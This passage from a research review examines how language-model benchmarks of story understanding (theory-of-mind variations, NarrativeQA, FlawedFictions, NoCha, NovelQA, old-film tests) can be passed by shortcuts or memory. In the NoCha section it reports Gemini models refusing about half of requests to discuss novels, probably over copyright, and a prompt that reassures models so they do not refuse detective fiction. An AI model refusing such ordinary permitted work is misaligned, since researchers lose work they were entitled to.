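| GPT-3.5's answer | Chocolate (99%) | Chocolate (95%) |

The percentages are the probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigned to the word. Ullman made three more changes to this story and four to one in which John leaves a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out:

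| Change | Probability of the wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

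Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply.

This is a good argument, but some of the altered stories are confusing. Ullman kept the original story's statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, even in the version where Mark has told him on the phone. A reader could take that statement as a hint that John still expects to find the cat in the basket. The story in which Sam fills the bag herself doesn't have this problem.

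A model's answer can also change because of a trivial detail in the prompt. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 made a second mistake about the transparent bag, when asked what Sam loves eating. He later traced this mistake to an extra space in the prompt. Without the space, the model favored the right answer, popcorn.

### No belief tracking, or a missed inference?

The models may have failed because they did not track beliefs at all and had only learned how such stories usually end. Or they may have been able to track beliefs but misread the unusual new sentence, for example by failing to infer that Sam can see the popcorn through a clear bag.

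Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to separate these explanations by stating the missing inferences one at a time. They used 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels, and ran each version 20 times. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

| Addition to the story | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
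| The character looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 scored 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two foods, so it was systematically following the label. Explaining transparency didn't help, but stating that the character recognized the contents nearly solved the problem. The sentence about the label works as a control because it is about the same length and also refers to the character's mind. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful sentence.

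Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but was less robust than people. That seems fair, but the result may have a simpler explanation. A model that followed the latest hint would show the same pattern, because the most helpful sentence points to the contents and the control sentence points to the label. In a further control, somebody could secretly swap the contents after the character has looked. She should then be wrong about what is inside, and following the latest hint would give the wrong answer.

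Even if GPT-4 only missed an inference, the mistake is still relevant, because understanding how beliefs form includes knowing that people usually recognize what they look at.

Researchers need to test people on the altered items too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. But according to Pi and colleagues, the same research found that people also did relatively poorly when the containers were transparent. If so, a model's failure on these stories is weaker evidence against belief tracking than it first appears.

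It also helps to test models on similar problems that don't involve a mind. For example, an old photograph can be wrong about where an object is now, just as a belief can. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the inner workings of two open models from 2024, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They found that some of the same components tracked the mismatch with reality in stories about false beliefs, stories about outdated photographs, and tasks without natural language.

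This suggests that the models rely partly on a general ability to keep two versions of the facts apart, which is a reasonable way to solve a false-belief story. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also use something specific to beliefs. But to identify which version a character believes, a model must also track what the character has seen and heard, which is what the transparent bag and the phone call test.

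### Later tests and current models

Two later tests, FANToM (2023) and OpenToM (2024), were designed to make shortcuts less useful. FANToM replaces the marble and basket with conversations that people leave and rejoin, so that each person misses part of what the others say. It uses several forms of question to test the same gap in knowledge, and a model that tracks who knows what should answer all of them consistently. OpenToM has longer stories whose characters have personalities and preferences that explain their actions. Its questions cover how characters feel about what happened as well as where they think an object is, so a model can't succeed just by following the object.

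Research has been slow to catch up with newer models. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers and found that most work on machine theory of mind used false-belief tests and that GPT models dominated the research. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review from July 2026, still illustrates the debate with GPT-3.5's failures and GPT-4's successes.

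None of these studies shows that the strongest models of 2026 still fail on the transparent bag, and such a failure would be surprising. In 2023, GPT-4 could already handle most of the transparent-container stories once it was told that the character recognized the contents, and models have improved a great deal since. The failure to infer that a character knows what is in a container from the fact that they can see inside it is best treated as a finding about 2023 models until somebody reproduces it on newer ones.

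A right answer to Ullman's stories would now prove little, because the stories have been online since February 2023. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed using transparent containers to detect models trained specifically on false-belief tasks, reasoning that such models would attribute false beliefs to characters who had none. But by 2025, developers could have trained models on the transparent versions too. To find out whether current models still have this weakness, researchers would need to alter the stories in new ways and compare the models' answers with people's.

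## Answering questions about short stories

Tests of motive and belief each focus on one kind of inference. Many other benchmarks test understanding more broadly, with questions about anything in a story, including names, places, the order of events and the reasons behind them. What a good score means depends largely on where the questions came from and whether a system needs the story to answer them.

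### Where the questions come from

*Deep Read*, a 1999 paper by Hirschman, Light and colleagues, presented a word-matching program and tested it on the Remedia exercises, which are for children in grades 3 to 6. Each of the 60 test stories is a simulated news report with a few who, what, when, where and why questions. The program picked the right sentence in the story almost 40% of the time. Random guessing would succeed only 4–5% of the time, since the stories average 20 sentences.

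One question is "Who gave books to the new library?", and in the sentence that answers it, Thomas Jefferson is "giving" the library his books. Before any processing, the question and the sentence share only the word "books". Reducing "gave" and "giving" to "give" adds a second match. The program adds a third by matching "who" to the person named in the sentence. Why-questions were the hardest, with scores of around 20%, because their answers are often whole sentences that repeat little of the question.

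For MCTest, Richardson and colleagues limited their online writers to a vocabulary of about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know. They also required that at least two of the four questions on each story depend on information from more than one sentence.

Other benchmarks generate their questions automatically. In bAbI, which researchers at Facebook released in 2015, a program generates both stories and questions from templates, using only about 150 different words. In a typical story, Anna might pick up an apple, carry it to the kitchen, put it down and go to the garden, and the question would be where the apple is. bAbI has 20 tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. The Children's Book Test, from the same period, takes 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book and removes a word from the next sentence. The system chooses the missing word from ten candidates of the same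 part of speech.

*Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced FairytaleQA, a set of 10,580 questions that education specialists wrote about 278 children's stories. Each question has a label for its narrative element (character, setting, action, feeling, causal relationship, outcome or prediction) and another for whether the text states the answer or the reader has to infer it. These labels let researchers see whether a system that does well overall is weak on, say, causal relationships.

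### Answering by word overlap

Richardson and colleagues used MCTest to test a method that only compares words. For each answer option, the method combines the words of the question and the option. It then slides a window of that many words along the story and adds up the matches at each position. A matching word that occurs *n* times in the story adds log(1 + 1/*n*), so rare words count for more.

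In the story about James the turtle, one question asks what he pulled off the shelves in the grocery store. The options are pudding, fries, food and splinters. The best match is the sentence in which he does this. "Grocery", "store", "off" and "shelves" each occur once in the story and add 0.69 points each. "The" occurs eight times, so it adds only 0.12 for each of its three appearances in the window. Together, these words give every option about 3.1 points. "Pudding" is also in the window, which raises its total to about 3.8, so the method picks the right answer by matching words, without using their meanings.

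The method would fail on the next question, which asks where James went after the grocery store. The best match is again the sentence about the grocery store, which contains none of the options, so they nearly tie. To break near-ties, the method subtracts points when an option's words are far from the question's words in the story. This favors "his room", because "room" is three words from "James" in a later paragraph. The right answer is a fast food restaurant, which the story mentions in the sentence right after the one about the grocery store.

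On the main set of 500 stories, the method scored 57.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. A system would get about the same score by knowing 44% of the answers and guessing the rest. The workers who checked the final questions answered 96.9% correctly. That figure excludes the 4% of workers who scored below 80%, one of whom answered 1,056 questions at close to chance.

The rule about using more than one sentence did not make the questions much harder for the method, which scored 60.4% on questions that their writers said needed one sentence and 55.5% on those they said needed several. A question can require a careful reader to use two sentences even when its answer is near the relevant words.

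### Withholding the story or the question

Word overlap at least uses the story. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured how well systems could do without it, or without the question. They kept existing neural networks as they were and spoiled the data. In the story-only version, each story came with a randomly chosen question. In the question-only version, random text replaced the story, with the candidate answers scattered through it. Here are some of their results for the Children's Book Test, where the "question" is the sentence with the missing word and guessing would score 10%:

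| Missing word | Network | Whole item | Question only | Story only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Gated attention reader | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Common noun | Gated attention reader | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Verb | Memory network | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Preposition | Memory network | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |

For verbs and prepositions, the memory network did slightly better without the story. This makes sense, since anyone can fill the gap in "she put the hat ___ her head" without knowing whose hat it is. Predicting names depends much more on the story, and the stronger network scored 24 points higher with it.

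Kaushik and Lipton also gave a version of the memory network only the last of the 20 sentences. It scored 22.8% on names, compared with 22.6% when given the full passage, but its score on common nouns fell from 31.6% to 24.8%. The similar scores on names probably mean that the memory network was bad at using the earlier sentences, rather than that those sentences don't matter, as could be the case with the Story Cloze Test. The gated attention reader scored more than three times as high on names.

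On 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, a network scored at least 50% when it was given the wrong questions. It scored 100% on task 20, about characters' motives, probably because the templates always place the same question at the same point in a story. If the only information so far is that Sam is tired, the question will be where Sam will go, and the answer will be the bedroom. On task 18, about the sizes of objects, the network scored 91% from the question alone and 93% from the question and story together.

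For comparison, the score on SQuAD, a test on factual articles, fell from 79.1 to 4.0 (out of 100) when the question was left intact but the passage was made mostly gibberish. Kaushik and Lipton took this as a sign of careful design. The format also explains part of the drop, though, because a system has to answer SQuAD questions by marking words in the passage.

People can answer questions without the story too. In the Gray Oral Reading Test, which schools and clinics use to assess children, a child reads short passages aloud and then answers multiple-choice questions about them. In *Comprehending the Gray Oral Reading Test Without Reading It* (2006), the psychologists Janice Keenan and Rebecca Betjemann reported that people given only the questions answered many of them correctly at rates well above chance. This undermines the test's main purpose, because a child who reads badly but knows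 a lot about the world may get those questions right.

In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) found that machines also beat chance on such tests when given only part of the passage or none of it. They suggested that exam writers could use this to check how much each question depends on general knowledge.

### What these controls can prove

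The participants in Keenan and Betjemann's study answered from general knowledge because they had no other information, so the result doesn't show that they can't read. Similarly, a model's high score without the story shows that the items can be answered without it, but the model may still use the story when it is provided.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models use context even when they could guess the answer without it. In natural language inference (NLI), a system decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. Models can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. Srikanth and Rudinger took items that a model had answered correctly this way and edited the first sentence so that a different answer became correct. Models that saw both sentences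 were able to change their answers to match, even though the second sentence still strongly suggested the original answer.

This doesn't rule out that some models rely on partial clues on some tests. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the idea to more tasks, including reading comprehension, by replacing part of an item with part of a different one and checking whether the model changed its answer. How much models relied on partial clues depended mainly on the dataset. The equivalent for MCTest would be to change the story so that James pulls cereal off the shelves instead of pudding, then check whether the model's answer changes.

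Comparing the two scores also doesn't show how often the stories helped or misled the model. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on models that diagnose the mistakes of AI agents, points out that the difference between a full score and a partial-input score equals gains minus losses. In the earlier example, where a model scores 68% without the stories and 74% with them, the stories may have helped on six questions in every 100 and misled the model on none, or helped on 20 and misled it on 14. Researchers can tell which by comparing the answers question by question.

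A low partial-input score can mislead too. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this by deliberately spoiling an NLI dataset. They added one code word to each sentence so that the pair of code words revealed the answer. For example, A with B meant "follows", while A with F meant "contradicts". Each code word appeared equally often with every answer, so a model that saw only one sentence could do no better than guess, while a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either.

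They found a naturally occurring version of the same problem in SNLI, a widely used NLI dataset. A model given only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items that had seemed to require real inference. In one item, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The right answer is "contradicts", which a model can apparently guess because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

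Word overlap in MCTest is a shortcut of this type, since it needs the story, the question and the options together. Test makers have to think of each such shortcut and try it on their test, and they can't think of them all.

### Finding plot holes

A test maker can stop the question from giving anything away by asking the same one about every story. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, ask whether a story contradicts itself, and where. Their benchmark, FlawedFictions, covers continuity errors, the most general kind of plot hole. If *F* is the set of statements that are true in a story, then a statement *e* in *F* is a continuity error when the rest of the story implies its opposite:

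*F* without *e* ⇒ not *e*

A fuller version of the definition also includes readers' beliefs about the world. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters try to find out what his last word meant. These events contradict each other only if the viewer also assumes that nobody could have heard Kane speak when he was alone.

To make flawed stories in quantity, Ahuja and colleagues edited existing ones, mostly with versions of GPT-4:

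1. The model divides a story into three acts and lists facts established in the first.
2. It rates how much each fact matters later. The program keeps facts of middling importance, since denying a trivial one changes nothing and denying a central one produces nonsense.
3. The model rewrites the story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
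5. A model checks the changed lines five times, and the program keeps the story if at least four checks find a contradiction.
6. At least three people judge whether the error is real, and the majority decides.

In one story, a farmer called Old Man Eckert never talks about his own affairs and then disappears. In the edited version, his neighbors discuss theories based on the personal stories he had told them over the years.

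People accepted about 70% of the errors. The final test has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, most of which come from FairytaleQA's collection or edits of it. One score is the share of stories a system correctly classifies as flawed or sound. A stricter score also requires the system, when a story is flawed, to point to a sentence that contains the error and one that it contradicts.

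| | Short stories: classified | Short stories: located | Long stories: classified | Long stories: located |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| People | 76% | 68% | Not tested | Not tested |

The human figures come from nine undergraduate English majors, who read 50 of the short stories, with three readers per story. This small sample gives a margin of error of around ten points, so the tie between Claude and the students is approximate. Claude and the students also made different mistakes. The students found only 64% of the errors, mostly because they overlooked details, but 84% of the errors they reported were real. Claude found 83% of the errors, and 73% of those it reported were real. Models sometimes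 mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction or objected to magic in a fairy tale.

The stricter score can also overstate the ability of a system that rarely reports errors. On the flawed stories, o1 located about a third of the errors, but it scored 65% overall because it almost never reported an error in a story without one.

On the long stories, no model did much better than one that always answers "no error". Length is probably the main reason, since the number of sentence pairs that might conflict grows with the square of the number of sentences. Within the short set, 13 of 14 models also did significantly worse on longer stories, although the correlations were weak (around −0.1 to −0.2). There is no human score for the long stories, so it's unknown whether people would do better. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show how well current ones would do.

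### Does detecting a plot hole require following the plot?

In FlawedFictions, a model edited every flawed story, while the sound ones are unedited human writing. A system could therefore look for signs of editing instead of contradictions. Some signs are easy to spot. In a retelling of the King Arthur legend, one added line calls Launcelot's mission "a testament to his unmatched skills", which sounds much more like a chatbot than the rest of the tale. A system might also have memorized the original text, a risk that is even greater with famous novels.

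Ahuja and colleagues argued that models weren't using such clues, because the models so often reported errors in the untouched stories. They also replaced the untouched stories with fully rewritten ones, in which the changed fact is false from the start. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as before. Both scored much lower when the replacements were flawed stories that GPT-4o had repaired by adding an explanation. But nobody had checked the repairs, so some of those stories may still have been flawed.

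This defense works for models that only received instructions, but it's weaker for models that learned from labeled examples, as the ending-only classifiers on the Story Cloze Test showed. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 70% of the FlawedFictions short stories, rewarding it for right answers. Its accuracy on held-out stories rose from 57% to 89%. With a penalty for long answers and a method that lets the model do some of its reasoning without writing it out, accuracy reached 94%. The answers then averaged six tokens, or pieces of words, about enough to write "yes" or "no" in the required format.

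That is 18 points above the English majors, although the model was small, was trained on about 290 stories, and wrote almost no reasoning. The model may have learned to detect contradictions in a single reading, but it seems more likely that it learned to recognize edited prose. Gurung and colleagues did not test for this, and the held-out set had only about 62 stories.

A partial-input control could help settle the question. The contradicted fact always comes from the first act, so deleting that act should remove the contradiction. If the trained model still labeled the remaining two acts as flawed, it would have to be using something other than the contradiction. The fully rewritten stories would be another good check, because a model has edited those too.

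### Plot holes in machine-written stories

Ahuja and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for errors in stories that models had written, with a second step to verify its findings. They had several models retell classic tales in a modern setting. The detector flagged errors in 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did best, and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini, which did worst. When models summarized fairy tales, it flagged errors in 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the summaries. In one summary, a dragon that is asleep for a year chases the prince, because the model left out the part where his brothers wake him.

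These are counts of reported errors, and the detector makes mistakes. When people checked 37 errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported in untouched stories, they accepted only eight. The comparison still suggests that the machine-written versions had more real errors, unless their style led the detector to raise more false alarms.

Newer models appear to contradict themselves much less often. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used o4-mini to search them for contradictions. It found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5 with reasoning, or about one error in every 11 stories. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.71, even though its stories averaged only 1,241 words.

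The true rates are probably higher. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, their checker found 55% of them, while two professional web novelists found 17%. But the novelists earned $1.00 per story and went through all 200 in two days, and anyone reading that fast will miss a lot. Their result is weak evidence of what a careful editor would catch.

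## Answering questions about whole novels and films

Test makers expected the length of novels and feature films to prevent many of the shortcuts that had made tests on short texts unreliable. A program that only compares words will often find the right sentence in a very short story because it has few to choose from. In a novel, the words of a question may occur in hundreds of places, and an event in the last chapter may depend on a remark in the second.

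### NarrativeQA

Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy because of how people had written the questions. People who write questions while looking at a passage tend to ask about a single sentence, which a system then only has to find. To prevent this, the team never showed the question writers the stories.

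"The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge" collected 1,567 stories, about half of them books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the rest film scripts. It matched each story with its plot summary on Wikipedia. Stories average about 60,000 tokens and summaries about 650. Online workers read only the summaries and wrote 46,765 questions for imaginary students who had read the full stories. The website stopped the workers from copying phrases. A system has to answer the questions in its own words from the full text.

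One question about *Ghostbusters II* is how Oscar is related to Dana. The answer is explicit in the summary, which mentions that Dana has had a son, Oscar. In the script, a reader can infer the answer from a scene in which Dana sets the brakes on a baby buggy and a man making faces at Oscar compliments her on her good-looking kid.

*ReadTwice* (2021), a paper on a system for reading long documents, explains why summaries should produce questions about the whole plot. One sentence of a summary may cover an entire chapter, so a question that combines two sentences will probably need information from different parts of the book. But the workers did not have to combine sentences, and the question about Oscar needs only one scene. In a sample of 300 questions, 31% asked for a person, 10% for a place and 9% for a reason.

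### Faults in the answer key

NarrativeQA became the best-known test of its kind, and many later collections of long-text tests included it. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) reported serious faults in NarrativeQA's test set. Eight of the 177 books came with a summary of something else, which made their 320 questions unanswerable. Eleven books were not narratives, and many texts contained web code and legal notices. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests, had already noted that some of NarrativeQA's questions name a main character who never appears in the text.

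Other faults were limited to single questions or answers. In one summary, rats abandon a ship and a new crew arrives from Liverpool, but the question asks why a new *ship* was brought in. In another story, Zuleika leaves Oxford on a special train, but one of the two reference answers to how she travels is "All of the undergraduate students," which doesn't answer the question.

Bonomo and colleagues removed the faulty books, along with the plays and film scripts, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku correct the remaining questions and answers. The model changed 38% of the items, but many of the changes only rephrased an acceptable answer. Two of the researchers checked 176 of the corrected items. When the model had changed only the question or only the answers, they accepted about 95% of its corrections. When it had changed both, they accepted 65%, so they dropped all such items. The cleaned test, LiteraryQA,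 has 138 books and 3,785 questions.

### Scoring by shared words

The scoring had problems too. Researchers had graded NarrativeQA with formulas that count words shared with a reference answer. One of them is the F1 score used for StoryCommonsense, applied to words instead of labels, so it penalizes both extra and missing words. Take the reference answer "her son" to the question about Oscar:

| System's answer | Shared words | F1 |
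| --- | --- | --- |
| her son | 2 | 1.00 |
| Oscar is her infant son | 2 | 0.57 |
| her brother | 1 | 0.50 |
| Dana is his mother | 0 | 0.00 |

The third answer is wrong and the fourth is right. The original human baseline had the same weakness because Kočiský and colleagues calculated it by scoring one person's answer against another's, so it partly measured how similarly two people phrase their answers.

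To see how much this mattered, Bonomo and colleagues had seven models answer 500 questions from each version of the test and rated every answer from 1 to 5. They then compared the ranking of the models by these ratings with the rankings by automatic scores. In the table, 1 means that the two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Scoring method | NarrativeQA | LiteraryQA |
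| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and other word forms | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| LLM judge with the reference answers | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Same judge, also given the plot summary | 0.32 | 0.69 |

The judge is Prometheus 2, a small open model trained for grading. These figures are rough because there were only seven models to rank (the 95% interval for 0.69 runs from 0.33 to 0.98), but F1 was clearly a poor guide. It ranked Claude 3.5 Haiku sixth, below several much smaller models, while the judge ranked it first. Low scores on NarrativeQA therefore don't show that a model failed to follow the books, since it may just have written longer answers.

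*LitSeg* (2026), a paper on dividing novels into passages for search, reports that automatic scoring on LiteraryQA, even by language models, marked down answers that contained correct details missing from the reference answer. The paper used human comparisons of the answers instead.

Multiple-choice questions are much easier to grade. QuALITY, a 2022 test, uses them with texts of about 5,000 tokens, longer than an MCTest story but shorter than a novel.

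### NoCha and pair scoring

True-or-false claims are also easy to grade, but anyone can get half of them right by guessing. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by pairing the claims. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, of which 63 were novels and story collections published in 2023 and 2024. The books average about 98,500 words.

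The team recruited 23 people who had already read such books for pleasure. Each wrote minimal pairs, which match a true claim about a book with a false one about the same event or character. The two claims differ in one small respect, so that anyone who can verify one can also reject the other. A model drafted one of the claims in about 30% of the pairs.

NoCha's website gives an example about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. A character called Nusis tries to work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens. The true claim is that she can't, despite her skills, and the false claim is that her skills let her work it out. Nusis fails because the "key" is actually the cure for a poison and opens no portal.

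The model gets the full book and one claim at a time, and it scores only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Suppose a model guesses "true" with probability *q*. It will label the true claim correctly with probability *q* and the false one with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected score is

*q* × (1 − *q*)

This is highest when *q* is one half, which gives 25%. A model that guesses "true" 80% of the time will score 16%. One that always answers "true" will score zero, as will one that doesn't distinguish between the two claims and labels them alike. This explains how all the openly available models in the study could score below 25%, one of them as low as 3.9%.

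These are the results for the other models:

| Model | Both claims right | True claims right | False claims right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |

Most of the models answered "false" too often, which lowered their scores under pair scoring. Each model was tested only on the books that fit its input limit, and the two Gemini models also refused about half of the requests, probably because of copyright. The six models still ranked in the same order on the 354 pairs that all of them completed.

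The human figure of 97.4% isn't comparable with the first column because it measures accuracy on single claims, not pairs. Other readers of six of the books agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 claims. GPT-4o labeled about 77% of single claims correctly, so the gap was about 20 points, not the 42 points between the human figure and GPT-4o's score in the first column. If the readers' four disagreements fell at random, they would have got about 95% of the pairs right.

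### Local and whole-book claims

For 121 of the pairs, readers recorded how much of the book a person would need to check the claims. The six models in the table did better when they needed less of it:

| Needed to check the pair | Share of pairs | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% |

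The top row covers only about 15 pairs, so 59.8% is a rough estimate. It's still far below what models scored on the popular "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers hide an unrelated sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. GPT-4 Turbo could do that perfectly in texts of 128,000 tokens.

Claims about a whole book may be harder for reasons besides length, such as needing more inference. A comparison using four short story collections isolates the effect of length better, because it tested models on the same claims with either the relevant story or the entire collection. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the entire collection, while the Gemini models' scores changed little. At least some models in 2024 therefore gave wrong answers with a long text that they could get right with a shorter one.

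Word matching was still useful on book-length texts. Karpinska and colleagues used a standard search program to pick the 50 excerpts from each book that best matched the words of a claim, on average 17% of the text. GPT-4o scored 51.0% on the shared pairs with only these excerpts, compared with 58.2% with the full books. The search program only finds relevant passages and the model still has to judge the claim, so this isn't a shortcut in the same sense as on MCTest. But a model can get a fairly good score without following a novel from beginning to end.

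The researchers also read the models' explanations for seven books they knew. Even when the label was right, the explanation was wrong 17% of the time for Claude 3 Opus and 22% for GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who had helped a character dispose of a body, but supported its answer with a line that isn't in the novel.

### Newer tests

Those NoCha scores are from mid-2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The test is still used, for example in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025). *NovelHopQA* (2025) has somewhat newer results on a similar problem. It varies both the length of an excerpt from a novel and the number of reasoning steps a question requires. Going from one step to four lowered accuracy by about 12 points on average. Doubling the length from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered most models'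 accuracy on one-step questions by four to six points. On four-step questions at 128,000 tokens, even the best models scored below 80%. The models tested included o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

DetectiveQA asks about detective novels, which should suit this kind of test because the solution usually depends on clues from much earlier in the book. The prompt in the *Mindscape-Aware* paper includes a reminder that the text is only detective fiction and an instruction not to worry about the risks, presumably because models might otherwise refuse to discuss a murder.

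*SagaScale* (2026) tests models on full-length novels in three ways. The model gets the novel itself, a fixed set of excerpts, or a search tool that it can use repeatedly. As with NoCha, each model answers questions only about novels that fit its input limit, so *SagaScale* warns against directly comparing scores between models. A model that accepts longer inputs may score lower just because it answers questions about longer books.

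### Answering from memory

Memorization is the main way a model can get around all these tests. Its training data may include a famous novel, along with summaries, reviews and study guides, so it may answer correctly without using the copy it is given. To measure this, researchers give the model the title and the questions but not the text. This test is a kind of partial-input control, and the model's score on it is called closed-book accuracy.

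Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *NovelQA*, reported it for their own benchmark, which has 2,305 questions about 89 novels with an average length of more than 200,000 tokens. Most of the question writers were students of English literature, and they chose novels they already knew well. They wrote half of the questions freely and the rest from templates, such as how many times one character has kissed another. GPT-4 wrote the wrong options, which the researchers then checked. The novels include *Les Misérables* and *Anne of Green Gables*, and the effect of their fame is easy to see:

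| Model and format | With the novel | Closed-book |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, four options | 71.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude 2.1, four options | 66.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4, written answers | 46.9% | 34.3% |
| Claude 2.1, written answers | 46.0% | 22.4% |

The multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. Rearranging the formula for guessing among four options gives an estimate of the share *k* of answers that a model knew, based on its accuracy *A*:

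*k* = (*A* − 0.25) / 0.75

By this estimate, GPT-4 could answer about 48% of the questions without guessing when it didn't have the novels, and 62% when it did. More than three-quarters of that 62% apparently didn't depend on having the text.

GPT-4 still seems to have benefited from reading the novels. It accepted at most 128,000 tokens, so Wang and colleagues had to cut off the ends of the longer ones. GPT-4 scored 83.2% when the evidence for an answer was in the first 100,000 tokens. When the evidence came later, it scored 59.2%, about the same as its overall closed-book score. It probably used the text when it had the relevant part and otherwise relied on memory and guessing.

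On 100 questions about five novels, students who had already read the books scored 97% on multiple choice and 90% on written answers. They answered the written version first, so they had already thought about the questions when they saw the options.

### Old Hollywood films

Films are also popular in public bets on AI, and they have the same problem with memory. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a test based on 61 films from 1929 to 1963, including *His Girl Friday* and *A Star Is Born*. It uses films that were popular at the box office but whose US copyright had probably lapsed, so that other researchers could legally use the same copies.

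Seven of the researchers watched the films and wrote 779 questions with four options each. Some ask about the plot, such as why a murderer doesn't leave the crime scene right away. Others ask what object neighbors keep using to cope with the heat, or whether a character or the viewer first sees a doctor enter a room.

Before testing anything on the films themselves, the team gave the questions to three frontier models with only the title and year. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.4% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 40.7% and GPT-5.5 answered 38.8%. A score of 40% implies that a model knew about 20% of the answers:

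(0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20

In other words, out of 100 questions, the model would answer 20 correctly without guessing at random, and get another 20 right by guessing at the remaining 80. It might answer the first 20 from memory of the film, or it might use general knowledge of old Hollywood plots to pick the most plausible option. Running the same questions without the titles would help to separate the two.

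To remove this advantage, Bamman and colleagues ranked the questions by how many of the three models had answered them correctly. They kept questions in that order, starting with those the fewest models got right, until the models' average accuracy reached 25%, the chance level. This left 628 questions. All three models must have answered nearly all of the 151 discarded questions correctly.

The researchers selected the remaining questions to produce the 25% average, so that average can't by itself show that the questions can't be answered from memory. Better evidence comes from five other models not used in the filtering, which scored between 20% and 27% without the films. But all five are small or less powerful models, and they may have memorized less about old films than the strongest models have.

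The filter also changed what the test covers. It removed 39% of the questions about how films represent gender and social groups, but only 13% of those about setting. Critics and fans write a lot about the first subject and much less about the second. Some of the discarded questions may have been good tests of understanding for anyone who hadn't read about the film.

### What the film scores compare

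The best result on the filtered questions was 61.1%, from Gemini 3 Flash with the full film and its soundtrack. The same model's scores with less information show where its answers came from:

| Input to Gemini 3 Flash | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Question only | 26.6% |
| 256 still frames without sound | 39.3% |
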